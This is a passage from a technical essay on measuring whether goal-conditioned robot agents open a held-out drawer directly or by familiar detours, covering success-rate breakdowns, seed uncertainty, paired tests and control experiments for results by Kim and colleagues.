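Once every run has a label, all the rates follow from three counts. Suppose N runs produce D direct successes, T detour successes and F failures. Each run belongs to exactly one group, so D + T + F = N, and

- plain success rate = (D + T) / N
- direct success rate = D / N
- detour success rate = T / N
- direct share = D / (D + T)

The plain rate is the direct rate plus the detour rate, and the direct share is the direct rate divided by the plain rate. Occasionally, a run succeeds by neither the direct route nor a familiar detour. The evaluator can count such runs separately or include them in T, but should state which.

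### Two invented agents

Suppose agents P and Q each make 100 runs of the drawer test.

| | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Direct successes | 48 | 45 |
| Detour successes | 32 | 5 |
| Failures | 20 | 50 |
| Plain success rate | 80% | 50% |
| Direct success rate | 48% | 45% |
| Direct share | 60% | 90% |

Agent Q has a much higher direct share than P, although it opened the drawer directly slightly less often. Its share is high because it seldom succeeds in any other way. If the window's button broke and all of P's detours failed, P's direct share would rise from 60% to 100% without any gain in skill, while its plain rate would fall to 48%. The direct share describes how an agent succeeds, so it should be reported with the two rates.

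### The results of the 2026 experiment

Kim and colleagues compared five methods on their held-out pairings:

- **HIQL** (hierarchical implicit Q-learning) is a two-level agent, with one policy for subgoals and another for actions.
- **GCIQL with dual goals** is a one-level agent that learns the values of actions. It receives each goal as a learned code that describes the goal by its distances from other states, an idea from *Dual Goal Representations* (2025).
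- **HIQL with dual goals** is the two-level agent with the same kind of code.
- **HIQL with analogies** receives a code for the change from start to goal instead of a code for the goal.
- **CTA** (Compositional Transduction with latent Analogies) is Kim and colleagues' own method, a two-level agent that combines analogies with the bilinear structure.

Each method was trained with four random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the network's initial weights, so each seed produces a different agent. The table gives the direct success rate in per cent, with the plain rate in brackets, averaged over the three pairings in the drawer scene and the five in the button puzzle.

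| Method | Scene | Puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| HIQL | 19 ± 10 (42 ± 12) | 37 ± 11 (69 ± 9) |
| GCIQL with dual goals | 51 ± 10 (63 ± 11) | 44 ± 11 (55 ± 12) |
| HIQL with dual goals | 45 ± 11 (87 ± 7) | 35 ± 17 (62 ± 13) |
| HIQL with analogies | 48 ± 14 (86 ± 6) | 66 ± 11 (95 ± 4) |
| CTA | 73 ± 9 (94 ± 4) | 80 ± 8 (100 ± 1) |

CTA has the highest average on both measures in both environments. The order of the other methods depends on the measure. In the scene, HIQL with dual goals beats GCIQL with dual goals on plain success (87% to 63%) but trails it on direct success (45% to 51%). In the puzzle, GCIQL with dual goals is last on plain success and third on direct success.

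The direct rate can also distinguish between methods that both reach the goal nearly every time. In the puzzle, HIQL with analogies and CTA differ by only 5 percentage points on plain success, on which CTA has no room to improve, but by 14 points on direct success.

Replacing dual goals with analogies in HIQL made little difference in the scene, where the direct rate rose from 45% to 48%. In the puzzle, it raised the direct rate from 35% to 66% and the plain rate from 62% to 95%. It also raised success on the benchmark's standard tasks for this puzzle from 16% to 50%. Describing the task as a change therefore seems to have helped considerably with the buttons, though it barely affected the average over all eight standard environments.

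CTA adds the bilinear structure to the analogies. Its direct rate was 25 points higher than that of HIQL with analogies in the scene and 14 points higher in the puzzle. CTA has about 20% fewer parameters, so a larger network does not explain the improvement.

### Results for each pairing

The averages hide large differences between the pairings. Kim and colleagues give the separate results in an appendix:

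| Held-out task | HIQL | GCIQL, dual goals | HIQL, dual goals | HIQL, analogies | CTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 8 (39) | 53 (81) | 21 (91) | 29 (99) | 57 (98) |
| Close the window | 23 (48) | 79 (84) | 42 (92) | 64 (99) | 83 (98) |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 26 (40) | 22 (25) | 71 (79) | 50 (60) | 80 (86) |
| Press button 5 (interior) | 38 (70) | 21 (29) | 28 (60) | 74 (94) | 74 (100) |
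| Press button 2 (edge) | 39 (72) | 53 (74) | 43 (70) | 64 (96) | 80 (100) |
| Press button 15 (corner) | 37 (64) | 57 (64) | 42 (68) | 57 (96) | 81 (100) |
| Press button 10 (interior) | 37 (74) | 24 (34) | 35 (56) | 72 (95) | 79 (100) |
| Press button 0 (corner) | 36 (66) | 66 (74) | 27 (54) | 61 (94) | 85 (100) |

The ranking of GCIQL and HIQL with dual goals reverses between plain and direct success for the drawer and the window, where GCIQL's direct rate is 32 and 37 points higher. For the cube, HIQL leads on both measures, by 49 points on direct success. These differences nearly cancel, so the averages are close.

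The cube also accounts for most of CTA's 22-point average lead over GCIQL in the scene. CTA's direct rate is 58 points higher for the cube, but only 4 points higher for both the drawer and the window. These separate results suggest that GCIQL nearly matches CTA on two of the pairings and mostly fails on the third, by either route, whereas the average alone would suggest that CTA has a general advantage in unseen contexts.

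A similar problem arose when Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, tested a system that helps robots correct their own failures. Across four tasks, it raised the success rate by an average of 3.9 points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 5.7). But the gain was 13.5 points on a task with a hammer, and the average without that task was only 0.7 points (−1.4 to 2.7). Someone who saw only the pooled result would have expected a small benefit on every task.

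In the puzzle, GCIQL with dual goals had direct rates of 21% and 24% for the two interior buttons and between 53% and 66% for the others, so its average of 44% isn't typical of either group. CTA's direct rates varied much less, from 74% to 85%. CTA had the highest direct rate for every pairing except button 5, where HIQL with analogies equalled it.

### Do the other methods prefer detours?

Kim and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that the methods they compared with CTA often prefer familiar detours. The detour rates, failure rates and direct shares can be used to check this interpretation. The following table gives percentages recalculated from their rounded averages, counting every success that was not direct as a detour.

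| Method | Scene: detour | Scene: failed | Scene: direct share | Puzzle: detour | Puzzle: failed | Puzzle: direct share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIQL | 23 | 58 | 45 | 32 | 31 | 54 |
| GCIQL with dual goals | 12 | 37 | 81 | 11 | 45 | 80 |
| HIQL with dual goals | 42 | 13 | 52 | 27 | 38 | 56 |
| HIQL with analogies | 38 | 14 | 56 | 29 | 5 | 69 |
| CTA | 21 | 6 | 78 | 20 | 0 | 80 |

The interpretation fits the three versions of HIQL, for which 45% to 69% of successes were direct, but not GCIQL with dual goals. GCIQL's successes were direct about as often as CTA's (81% and 80%, against 78% and 80%). Its direct success rate was lower because it failed much more often, and it took fewer detours than CTA in both environments.

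GCIQL's high share does not necessarily mean that it favours the direct route. A detour requires several manipulations in sequence, and GCIQL may be poor at such sequences. On the benchmark's standard scene tasks, which can involve up to eight manipulations, it succeeded in 53% of runs, compared with 87% for HIQL with dual goals. Among the held-out test runs that were not direct successes, CTA reached the goal by another route in 21 of every 27, and GCIQL in 12 of every 49. Some of GCIQL's failures could be detours it began and could not finish, but the published rates do not show which routes were attempted.

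Any tendency to take detours depends on the pairing as well as the method. For the drawer, the three versions of HIQL had direct shares between 21% and 29%, while CTA had 58%. For the cube, HIQL with dual goals had a direct share of 90%, almost the same as CTA's 93%. If placing the cube is the hardest step by either route, an agent gains little from moving to a familiar context first.

The best evidence for Kim and colleagues' view comes from the comparison between CTA and HIQL with analogies, since both have two levels and receive the same description of the change. In the scene, CTA had 25 more direct successes per 100 runs, 17 fewer detours and 8 fewer failures. In the puzzle, it had 14 more direct successes, 9 fewer detours and 5 fewer failures. Most of the increase in direct successes was matched by a fall in detours, as one would expect if the bilinear structure helps an agent carry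 a known action into a new context.

### What the ± figures mean

Kim and colleagues describe the figures after the ± signs as standard deviations, but it is not entirely clear what varies. They mention four seeds in the captions, while in the text they refer to the last three evaluations during training. The standard deviations could be across the seeds, the evaluations, or all twelve combinations.

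Kim and colleagues say they followed the evaluation method of OGBench, for which Park and colleagues report the standard deviation across seeds. *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same method in more detail. It tests each seed at three points in training, on five tasks, with 50 attempts at each. It averages the resulting 750 attempts into one score per seed, then calculates the standard deviation across seeds. Kim and colleagues' figures for single pairings are most likely standard deviations across seeds too.

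The twenty figures beside their overall averages each equal the average of the standard deviations for the separate pairings, not the standard deviation of the overall rate. For example, CTA's direct rates in the scene have standard deviations of 12, 7 and 8, which average to the 9 in the summary. Overall rates can vary less from seed to seed than the separate ones, because an agent that does badly with the drawer may do well with the window. If the three results varied independently, the standard deviation of CTA's overall direct rate would be about 5. If the same four agents took all three tests, it could be at most 9.

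### Uncertainty from four seeds

A standard deviation describes how much the agents differ, while a reader usually wants to know how far the average might be from the true one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual calculation. For n seeds with an average score x̄ and a standard deviation s, the 95% confidence interval is

x̄ ± t · s / √n,

where t depends on n. With four seeds, t is 3.18, so the interval extends about 1.6 standard deviations on each side. CTA's direct rate for the drawer was 57% with a standard deviation of 12, which gives an interval from 38% to 76%.

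The interval is this wide because each method had only four training runs. With the usual 50 attempts per evaluation, each method made 600 attempts at each pairing, which would give an interval of only 4 points on each side if all the attempts were independent. But the 150 attempts for one seed, 50 at each of three points in training, come from the same training run, so they give little information about what another run would produce. If the true direct rate were 57% for every seed, the four measured rates would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 4 points. The reported standard deviation was 12 points, so the training runs themselves probably differed, and more attempts with the same four would not remove that uncertainty.

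The same reasoning supports some comparisons between methods but not others. These intervals are recalculated on the assumption that the ± figures are standard deviations across seeds.

| Comparison | Measure | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTA over HIQL with analogies, drawer | Direct | 28 | 7 to 49 |
| CTA over GCIQL with dual goals, drawer | Direct | 4 | −22 to 30 |
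| HIQL over GCIQL, both with dual goals, scene average | Plain | 24 | 7 to 41 |
| GCIQL over HIQL, both with dual goals, scene average | Direct | 6 | −12 to 24 |
| GCIQL over HIQL, both with dual goals, drawer | Direct | 32 | 5 to 59 |

CTA opened the drawer directly more often than HIQL with analogies, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though CTA's lead over GCIQL could easily be. HIQL's lead over GCIQL on plain success in the scene is fairly secure, but GCIQL's average lead over HIQL on direct success is not. The evidence that the two methods swap order is stronger for the drawer, and stronger still for the window, where GCIQL leads by 37 points, with an interval of roughly 23 to 51.

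When many differences are tested, some are likely to appear significant by chance. Comparing CTA with four other methods on eight pairings takes 32 comparisons, and a 5% threshold would produce one or two false findings on average even if no real differences existed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends correcting for multiple comparisons. Kim and colleagues bold every score within 95% of the best, which helps readers find the leading methods but does not test whether a lead is due to chance.

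### Two rates from the same runs

Every direct success also counts towards the plain rate, and this overlap affects calculations that combine the two rates. In the invented example, agent P's plain rate exceeded its direct rate by 32 points. This difference is the detour rate, 32 runs out of 100, and its standard error is 4.7 points. Treating the two rates as if they came from different sets of 100 runs would incorrectly give a standard error of 6.4 points.

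The uncertainty in the direct share can't be calculated from the published figures without the results for each seed. GCIQL with dual goals had a direct rate of 53 ± 17% for the drawer and a plain rate of 81 ± 16%, so its direct share was 65%. If the agents with high plain rates also had high direct rates, the standard deviation of the share between seeds might be only about 8 points. If the two rates varied independently, it would be about 25 points.

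The problem almost disappears when an agent nearly always succeeds. CTA's plain rate in the puzzle was 100% to the nearest percentage point, so its direct share there is practically the same as its direct rate and just as uncertain.

Reporting the rate for each seed would also show whether any agent's rate is close to the average. HIQL with dual goals pressed button 10 directly in 35 ± 25% of runs. Four agents with direct rates of 5%, 25%, 45% and 65% would produce almost exactly that result, but so would four with rates of 10%, 15%, 55% and 60%. In the second case, training would seem to lead to one of two habits, and it would be worth finding out what the two better agents had learned.

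### Reporting counts

The simplest improvement is to publish the number of direct successes, detour successes and failures for each seed and pairing. Percentages alone don't show how many runs they are based on. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluations of robot manipulation are often limited to between 10 and 60 trials, and that researchers often do not report whether their comparisons are statistically valid.

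For a single trained agent, counts are enough to calculate an interval. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses the Wilson interval, which works better than simpler formulas when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. For k successes in n independent runs, with p = k/n and z = 1.96, its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

Nine successes in ten runs give an interval from 60% to 98%. For agent P, the intervals are 71% to 87% for the plain rate and 38% to 58% for the direct rate. The direct share is 48 out of 80 successes, with an interval from 49% to 70%. This interval is the widest of the three because the direct share excludes failed runs, which leaves a smaller sample. These intervals apply only to agent P as trained and do not cover the differences that training with another seed would bring.

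### Comparing agents on the same starts

To compare two agents, the evaluator can run both from the same starting states with the same goals. Some starts are harder than others, and pairing the runs stops a lucky set of starts from favouring one agent. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) calculates the difference between two robot systems A and B as

Δ = (n₀₁ − n₁₀) / N,

where n₀₁ counts the starts from which only B succeeded, n₁₀ counts those from which only A succeeded, and N is the total. Starts with the same result for both systems do not affect the difference. McNemar's test then estimates how likely such an imbalance between n₀₁ and n₁₀ would be if the two systems were equally good. The same formula works for direct success if "succeeded" means "succeeded directly".

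Published averages cannot replace these counts. Suppose agent A opens the drawer directly from 60 of 100 starts and agent B from 50. Both of these tables are possible:

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed directly | 50 | 20 |
| Only A | 10 | 40 |
| Only B | 0 | 30 |
| Neither | 40 | 10 |
| McNemar p-value | 0.002 | about 0.28 |

In the first case, agent A is better from ten starts and never worse, which would be very unlikely if the agents were equally good. In the second, the same 10-point difference could easily be due to chance.

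This uncertainty affects much published research. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examined claims of a new best result on several robot benchmarks. On the popular LIBERO benchmark, the published averages were enough to prove statistical significance for only 19.8% of the claims. On RoboTwin 2.0 the figure was 73.7%, partly because it had fewer reported results, with larger gaps between them. Many of the other improvements may be real, but proving it would require the paired results for each task.

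The number of starts needed depends on how often one agent succeeds from a start where the other fails. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives 57 matched pairs as the number needed to detect a 20-point difference between two policies at the usual level of reliability. Detecting the 4-point difference between CTA and GCIQL on the drawer would take far more.

Running the agent several times from each start also helps, as long as the analysis does not treat the repeats as independent. Sheng and colleagues ran an unchanged robot policy three times from each starting scene. In 39% to 60% of scenes, depending on the task, some runs succeeded and others failed, because the policy chose its actions partly at random. They therefore calculated intervals by a bootstrap over scenes, which draws scenes at random with replacement, keeps all the repeats of each scene together, and recalculates the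 result, thousands of times over. In the drawer test, repeats could also show whether an agent always takes the detour from a given start or sometimes pulls the drawer directly.

Testing both agents in the same session is also safer. When Sheng and colleagues repeated one test eleven times with identical code, the success rate of the unchanged policy varied by up to 14.5 points, more than they expected from chance. They did not find the cause. If one agent's rate came from an earlier session, such a shift could look like an effect of the method.

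### Adding and pairing seeds

Matched starts improve the comparison between two particular agents, but comparing the methods that trained them requires more seeds. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) trains every variant of its method with the same 50 seeds, so that runs with the same seed begin from the same random state. It calculates the difference between two variants for each seed, averages the 50 differences, and bootstraps over the seeds to obtain an interval.

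For the held-out tests, the evaluator would draw each seed together with all its results, so each recalculation uses the same agents for the direct rate, the plain rate and the direct share. This accounts for the link between the rates without a special formula. If the same agents took all the tests, it also gives a correct interval for the average over the pairings.

A bootstrap is unreliable with only four seeds, because they allow just 35 different samples and none can contain a result outside the observed range. Researchers disagree about how many seeds are enough:

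- *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow with three training runs but gave good estimates with as few as ten.
- *Position* (2024) concluded that comparisons over a set of environments need at least 100 seeds for each method in each environment.
- *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap for most comparisons, but also checking whether the data suit the t interval, which can be narrower.

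These recommendations come from different tasks and summary scores, so none of them transfers exactly to direct success rates. Ten seeds is a reasonable minimum for an experiment that takes as little compute as the drawer test. With ten seeds, the t interval would extend 0.7 standard deviations on each side, compared with 1.6 for four, and CTA's interval for the drawer would shrink to between 48% and 66% if the average and the standard deviation stayed the same. If ten seeds take too much compute, the evaluator can report the four separate rates and use the t interval, which at least accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from four results.

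On a real robot, each additional run also takes time. Snyder and colleagues developed a test that checks the evidence after every pair of trials and stops once it is strong enough. Repeating an ordinary significance test this way would produce too many false findings, but theirs limits that risk however often the evaluator checks. It needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests that fix the number in advance. The method accepts any score with a lower and an upper limit, so an evaluator could score each run 1 for a direct success and 0 for anything else, while recording detours and failures separately.

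## Checking for accidental success and other explanations

The arm may directly open the drawer beside a closed, unlocked window for reasons other than its goal. It may also take a detour even when it is able to pull the drawer. Five control tests can help check for these possibilities: giving the agent a wrong goal, varying the step limit, blocking the detour, testing the task in a familiar context, and retraining with the withheld pairings restored.

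All five controls are proposals for the drawer test, and Kim and colleagues report none of them for their held-out pairings. Their standard benchmark results cannot replace the last two controls, because they come from agents trained on the complete data but with other goals. Kim and colleagues did check which parts of their method matter. For example, replacing its description of the change with an older kind cut average success on the standard manipulation tasks from 56.3% to 1.4%. But success by any route counts in that comparison, so it does not help explain a direct success or a detour.

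### Giving the agent a wrong goal

An arm trained on random handling of objects may sometimes open the drawer regardless of its goal. A run ends as soon as the scene matches the goal, so an arm that passes through that state on its way to something else gets full credit.

To measure how often an agent reaches the target by accident, the evaluator keeps the starting state, gives the agent a different goal, and checks at every step whether the scene matches the original target. The share of runs that reach the original target is the chance rate. The evaluator should label these successful runs as direct or indirect by the usual rule, because each kind of success has its own chance rate.

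Putting the cube in the drawer is a poor choice of wrong goal for the drawer test, because the arm has to open the drawer first and so reaches the test's target on purpose. Moving the cube to another place on the table is better, and using several wrong goals is better still. Giving the agent no goal is harder. In the method of Kim and colleagues, a goal identical to the starting state seems a natural way to do this, since it gives a change of zero. But their policies never train with the current state as the goal, so the agent might behave oddly simply because the input is new.

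A rough chance rate for the button puzzle can be calculated from an agent that ignores its goal and presses the 16 buttons at random. It succeeds directly, with its first press, in 6.3% of runs. In about another 0.7%, it succeeds within three presses by pressing one other button twice and the target once. Every direct rate in the puzzle was at least 21%, so random pressing cannot explain them. A high direct share does not rule out chance, however, since about 90% of the random agent's few successes would be direct. In the drawer test, HIQL had a direct rate of only 8%, and without a wrong-goal test it is unclear whether that is better than chance.

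The chance rate can depend heavily on the scene. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) gave an empty instruction to OpenVLA-OFT, a robot policy that normally follows written instructions. On a set of simulated tasks that all use the same scene, so that only the instruction identifies the task, its success rate fell from 98.8% to 12.0%. On another set, where the scene is enough to identify the task, it fell only from 99.2% to 96.0%.

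*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a stricter version of the test, which replaces the instruction with one for another task and checks the final scene against every task's goal. On the set where the layout predicts the task, the policy completed the scene's usual task in 97% to 100% of runs and the instructed one in at most 1%. Without the check against every goal, the low success rate on the swapped instruction could be mistaken for clumsiness.

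An evaluator can also train a separate agent that never receives a goal, to measure how often it can succeed from the scene alone. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy trained on camera images alone succeeded in 44.6% of runs across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for one that also received instructions. These similar scores do not prove that the instructed policy ignored its instructions, since the two policies could have succeeded in different ways.

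### Correcting for chance

Suppose an agent succeeds in 40% of runs with the right goal and reaches the same target in 25% of runs with a wrong one. The usual correction is

(observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.20.

The formula assumes only two kinds of run. In a fraction k of runs, the agent pursues the goal and always succeeds. In the rest, it behaves as it would with a wrong goal and succeeds at the chance rate c. The observed success rate is then k + (1 − k)c, and solving for k gives the formula. Here the agent would have pursued the goal in 20% of runs and succeeded by chance in another 20%.

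The corrected figure is less certain than the two rates used to calculate it. If each rate came from 100 independent runs, the 95% interval for k would be about 0.04 to 0.36.

The assumption can also fail. An arm that pursues its goal may still drop the handle, and then k understates how often it was trying. Or an arm pursuing the wrong goal may move away from the drawer, which makes the measured chance rate too low for an agent that is merely confused. If there are enough runs to rule out noise, a corrected value below zero is a sign that the two-kinds model does not fit.

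Differences between starting states cause a less obvious error. Suppose the chance rate is 50% from half of the starts (the easy ones) and zero from the rest (the hard ones), which averages 25%. An observed rate of 40% could come from an agent that pursues the goal in 60% of runs from the easy starts and never from the hard ones, or from one that pursues it in 30% of runs from the hard starts and never from the easy ones. The true average of k is 0.30 in the first case and 0.15 in the second, but the formula gives 0.20 for both. With enough runs, calculating k separately for each start avoids this error.

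Deliberate detours further complicate the correction for direct success, because they are neither direct successes nor guesses. Suppose 40% of runs are direct successes, 50% are deliberate detours and 10% fail, with a direct chance rate of 25%. The formula treats the detours as failed guesses and gives a corrected rate of 20%. But if guesses never end in a detour, only about 13% of the runs were guesses, and the agent deliberately took the direct route in about 37%. It is therefore safer to report the direct rates under the right and wrong goals side by side, and to add a corrected value only when detours are rare.

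A simple comparison can be enough, without any formula. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, then moved the coin to random places. The agents mostly ignored the coin and ran to the end. Because an agent can hit a coin by accident on the way, the researchers calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible. The real agents missed it somewhat less often than that, so they had not ignored it completely.

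### Varying the step limit

A chance rate applies only to the step limit under which the evaluator measured it. If an agent that ignores its goal has a 3% chance of hitting the target in every 50 steps, it succeeds in 6% of runs with a limit of 100 steps and 26% with a limit of 500. The scene's step limit has to be long enough for the benchmark's longest task, which takes eight manipulations, so an agent in the drawer test could have plenty of time to succeed by accident.

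The evaluator can assess shorter limits without new runs by recording when each run first reached the goal and plotting the share of runs that had succeeded by each step. Direct pulls should produce an early rise that soon levels off, and detours a second, later rise. Accidental successes tend to accumulate slowly throughout the run. If the share is still rising long after the slowest sensible route would have finished, the late successes are worth checking in the recordings, since they may be accidents or recoveries from a lost grip.

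A short time limit cannot force the agent to take the direct route. The agents in the drawer test receive the state and the goal but not the time remaining, so an agent that favours the detour will start it as usual and run out of time. Its failure adds no information beyond the label, which already records that the agent did not take the direct route.

### Blocking the detour

Removing the detour can show whether the agent is unable to pull the drawer in this context or only ranks the detour higher. If it pulls the drawer once the detour is gone, it was already able to do so.

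Fixing the window's lock in the unlocked position blocks only one of the two short detours, so the evaluator also has to hold the window shut. The agent can then open the drawer only while the window is closed and unlocked, so every success is direct and nobody has to label the runs.

The agent that used analogies without the bilinear structure would suit this test, since most of its successes on the drawer were detours. If it still succeeded 90% of the time with the detours blocked, it could have pulled the drawer in most of the cases where it took a detour. If it succeeded about 29% of the time, its direct rate in the ordinary test, it more likely took the detours because it couldn't pull the drawer, though there could be other explanations.

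A failure is harder to interpret because the agent isn't told that the detour is blocked. Suppose the arm presses the dead button and the window stays unlocked. An agent without memory is now in almost the same state as before, so it may keep pressing the button until time runs out. Park and colleagues test most of their reference agents using the average action instead of a randomly sampled one, which removes one way out of such a loop. They do sample in their drawing task, partly to stop agents from getting stuck. An agent that can pull the drawer could therefore fail the blocked test because it keeps trying the button.

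Blocking can also create another unfamiliar context. A clamp on the window or a missing button changes what the agent observes from the first step. A dead button that looks normal avoids this at the start, but pressing it may produce a scene that never occurred in training, such as a pressed button beside an unlocked window. Park and colleagues note that all their tasks assume the same dynamics in training and testing, and a dead button breaks that assumption. The agent then faces a new rule about buttons as well as a new pairing of task and context.

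The evaluator can measure this side effect with a familiar task that needs neither the window nor its button, such as closing the drawer in the same context. If blocking lowers success on that task from 90% to 60%, the block itself is impairing the agent, and a failure to open the drawer is weak evidence about the held-out pairing. If success doesn't change, the block probably hasn't disturbed the agent much, although the agent could still get stuck in a loop at the dead button.

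Two further tests avoid the loop. In the first, the evaluator starts the run with the gripper already on the drawer handle, so that pulling is the nearest useful action. In the second, which suits agents with two levels, the evaluator bypasses the high-level policy and gives the low-level policy a half-open drawer as its subgoal. If the arm pulls, the low-level policy has the skill and the high-level policy probably caused the detour. Success in either test is weaker evidence than an unaided direct run, because the evaluator has made part of the decision for the agent.

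### Testing a familiar context and restoring the data

An agent that cannot open a drawer anywhere will also fail to open one beside a closed, unlocked window. The evaluator should therefore test the same task in a context where the training data include it, for example with the window open, using similar positions for the arm and the cube. If the agent opens the drawer directly in 85% of those runs but only 30% of the held-out ones, the context makes a difference. If both rates are near 30%, the agent has trouble with the drawer itself, and the held-out test has not shown a separate problem with combining the task and context. Other tasks are also worth testing in the held-out context, since the agent may do badly at everything there.

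This control doesn't rule out that the held-out case is harder for reasons unrelated to the missing data. Retraining the agent with the withheld pairing restored tests for that. If the direct rate rises from 30% to 85%, the agent could learn the pull in this context and had lacked the examples. If it stays at 30%, the missing examples were not the main obstacle, and the agent might find this pull difficult or favour the detour even after seeing the direct route.

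The number of restored examples can be informative too. In the coin game, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' pursuit of it. For the drawer, the evaluator could restore 7, 34 and then all 338 of the removed executions. If the direct rate rose sharply after only seven were restored, that would suggest the agent had nearly generalised already. It would also suggest that a handful of executions missed during removal could inflate the direct rate in the original test.

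Restoring the pairing also gives the agent back ordinary practice at moving the arm, so the comparison needs the control with random cuts described earlier. Incidental changes to a dataset can greatly affect performance. Park and colleagues found that removing the random noise from the scripted controllers' actions reduced success at moving a single cube from 99% to 6%, although the recordings still showed the same task. Retraining is practical at this scale. Their reference agents each take two to five hours on one graphics card when they receive full states, so five methods with four seeds would need roughly 40 to 100 hours.

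The retrained agent can also help explain individual failures. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) examines a robot policy that received no information about the position of its own arm and often failed to grasp objects. The experiment restarted failed runs from exact copies of the scene and let the complete policy take over. The complete policy rescued 94.4% of the runs when it took over just before the grasp and 91.7% at the grasp, whereas the deprived policy rescued 5.6% of its own failures. Those scenes were therefore recoverable, and the missing information was the problem. In the drawer test, the evaluator could save the scene when the arm first turns towards the window's button and let the retrained agent continue from there. A direct pull would show that an agent that had practised this pairing could still open the drawer from that point.

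### The latent-learning mazes

The maze experiments of Lampinen and colleagues combine several of these controls. They take their name from studies of latent learning, in which rats explored a maze when they weren't hungry or thirsty, and later used what they had learned to go straight to the food or water when they needed it. Similarly, the agents had to find the withheld objects, which they had often passed but never been sent to in that maze.

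The reinforcement-learning and imitation-learning agents saw only the five-by-five grid of squares around them. Their training required them to reproduce their observations, so they could not discard information about the objects they passed. The tests with objects from training and new starting places serve as the familiar comparison.

Lampinen and colleagues tested each kind of agent with and without "oracle retrieval", which gives the agent recordings of relevant past episodes to use while it acts. "Oracle" means that the experimenters chose the episodes, so the agent did not have to find them in its own memory.

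| Agent | Training mazes | Withheld objects, without retrieval | Withheld objects, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from images | 3,072 | Well below trained objects | Significantly better, still well below trained objects |
| Imitation from text | 100 | Well below trained objects | Significantly better, still well below trained objects |

Lampinen and colleagues show the success rates in bar charts with 95% confidence intervals and discuss their order, but don't state the percentages. The reinforcement-learning results cover three training runs. The familiar comparison makes it unlikely that poor general navigation explains the gap. The benefit of retrieval suggests that the agents' past experience contained useful information that they could not apply without it.

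Agents can also succeed by chance here. Lampinen and colleagues note that even the agents without retrieval did better than the models in their text experiments, because exploration alone yields some success. In one text experiment, a model learned thousands of codebooks, each translating 40 symbols into others. It could recite a codebook and could apply one given in its context. But it scored close to zero when it had to use a codebook from memory to encode symbols it had never encoded with that codebook. The model had no chance to recover from a wrong answer, whereas an agent in a maze can keep moving after a wrong turn.

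The experiments do not estimate how much success exploration alone would produce. A wrong-goal test could estimate this by sending the agent to another object and counting how often it reaches the withheld one within the same time. The comparison between agents with and without retrieval partly makes up for the lack of such a test, because both can explore. But retrieval might also make an agent explore more efficiently, so some of the improvement may not come from knowing where the object is.

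Other comparisons rule out simpler explanations for the benefit of retrieval. In the text mazes, larger batches or longer training sequences generally helped little. In a separate text experiment, supplying irrelevant past examples did not help. But retrieval was not enough by itself. Even reinforcement-learning agents with retrieval did badly on the withheld objects when Lampinen and colleagues trained them on 100 mazes instead of 3,072, or gave them one goal per episode instead of five.

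Another possible explanation for the imitation agents' results is that they followed an old route until they passed the withheld object. They could do this because their retrieved episodes came from the same maze, showed the object, and began at or near the agent's current position. This would still be using past experience, but it would be closer to replaying a familiar path than to working out a new one. Retrieving episodes with distant starting points would test this explanation, though Lampinen and colleagues found the nearby starts necessary.

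### Planned and accidental detours

Here, a detour is planned if the agent changes the context because of the goal it was given, even if it hasn't worked out the whole route in advance. A detour is accidental if the agent would have changed the context anyway and happened to reach the goal.

The simplest test is to keep the same starting state and change the goal. Suppose the arm locks the window first in 70 of 100 runs when the goal is an open drawer. If it also locks the window first in 65 of 100 runs when the goal is to move the cube, which doesn't require the lock, then locking the window is mostly a habit. If it does so in only 5, the detour depends on the goal. The evaluator should count first manipulations rather than final successes, because the agent can start a detour out of habit and never complete it.

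Langosco and colleagues offer a more formal measure. They compare how probable a route is for an agent pursuing some goal with how probable it is for a "device" that follows fixed rules without a goal. In a small grid world, the measure gave a 99.99% probability that a policy which always reached its goal was an agent, and 6.7% for one that got stuck when its starting position changed. But it also gave 99.99% for a policy that went directly to where the goal used to be. A high score therefore shows that a policy is pursuing a goal, which may not be the one the evaluator set. The calculation also becomes impractical in large environments, so changing the goal is the more useful test for a robot arm.

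An agent's value estimates can add evidence, but they do not always match its behaviour. In the coin game, the agent's value estimates were highest at the wall at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the state with the highest estimated value. The same mismatch could occur in the drawer test, where Kim and colleagues inferred the agents' value estimates from the route, so the evaluator should measure those estimates directly.

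### Reading the controls together

The following table shows four patterns, with invented direct success rates in per cent. It assumes that the blocked scene does not disturb familiar tasks and that the wrong goals do not require opening the drawer.

| Held-out test | Wrong goal | Detours blocked | Familiar context | Pairing restored | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 3 | 80 | 85 | 85 | The agent has carried the skill into the new context. |
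| 20 | 3 | 75 | 85 | 60 | The agent can act directly but usually takes the detour. |
| 20 | 3 | 20 | 85 | 80 | The agent has not carried the skill over, unless it is stuck trying the blocked detour. |
| 20 | 19 | 21 | 22 | 24 | The agent opens the drawer now and then, whatever its goal. |

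## Applying the method to instructed robots and language-model agents

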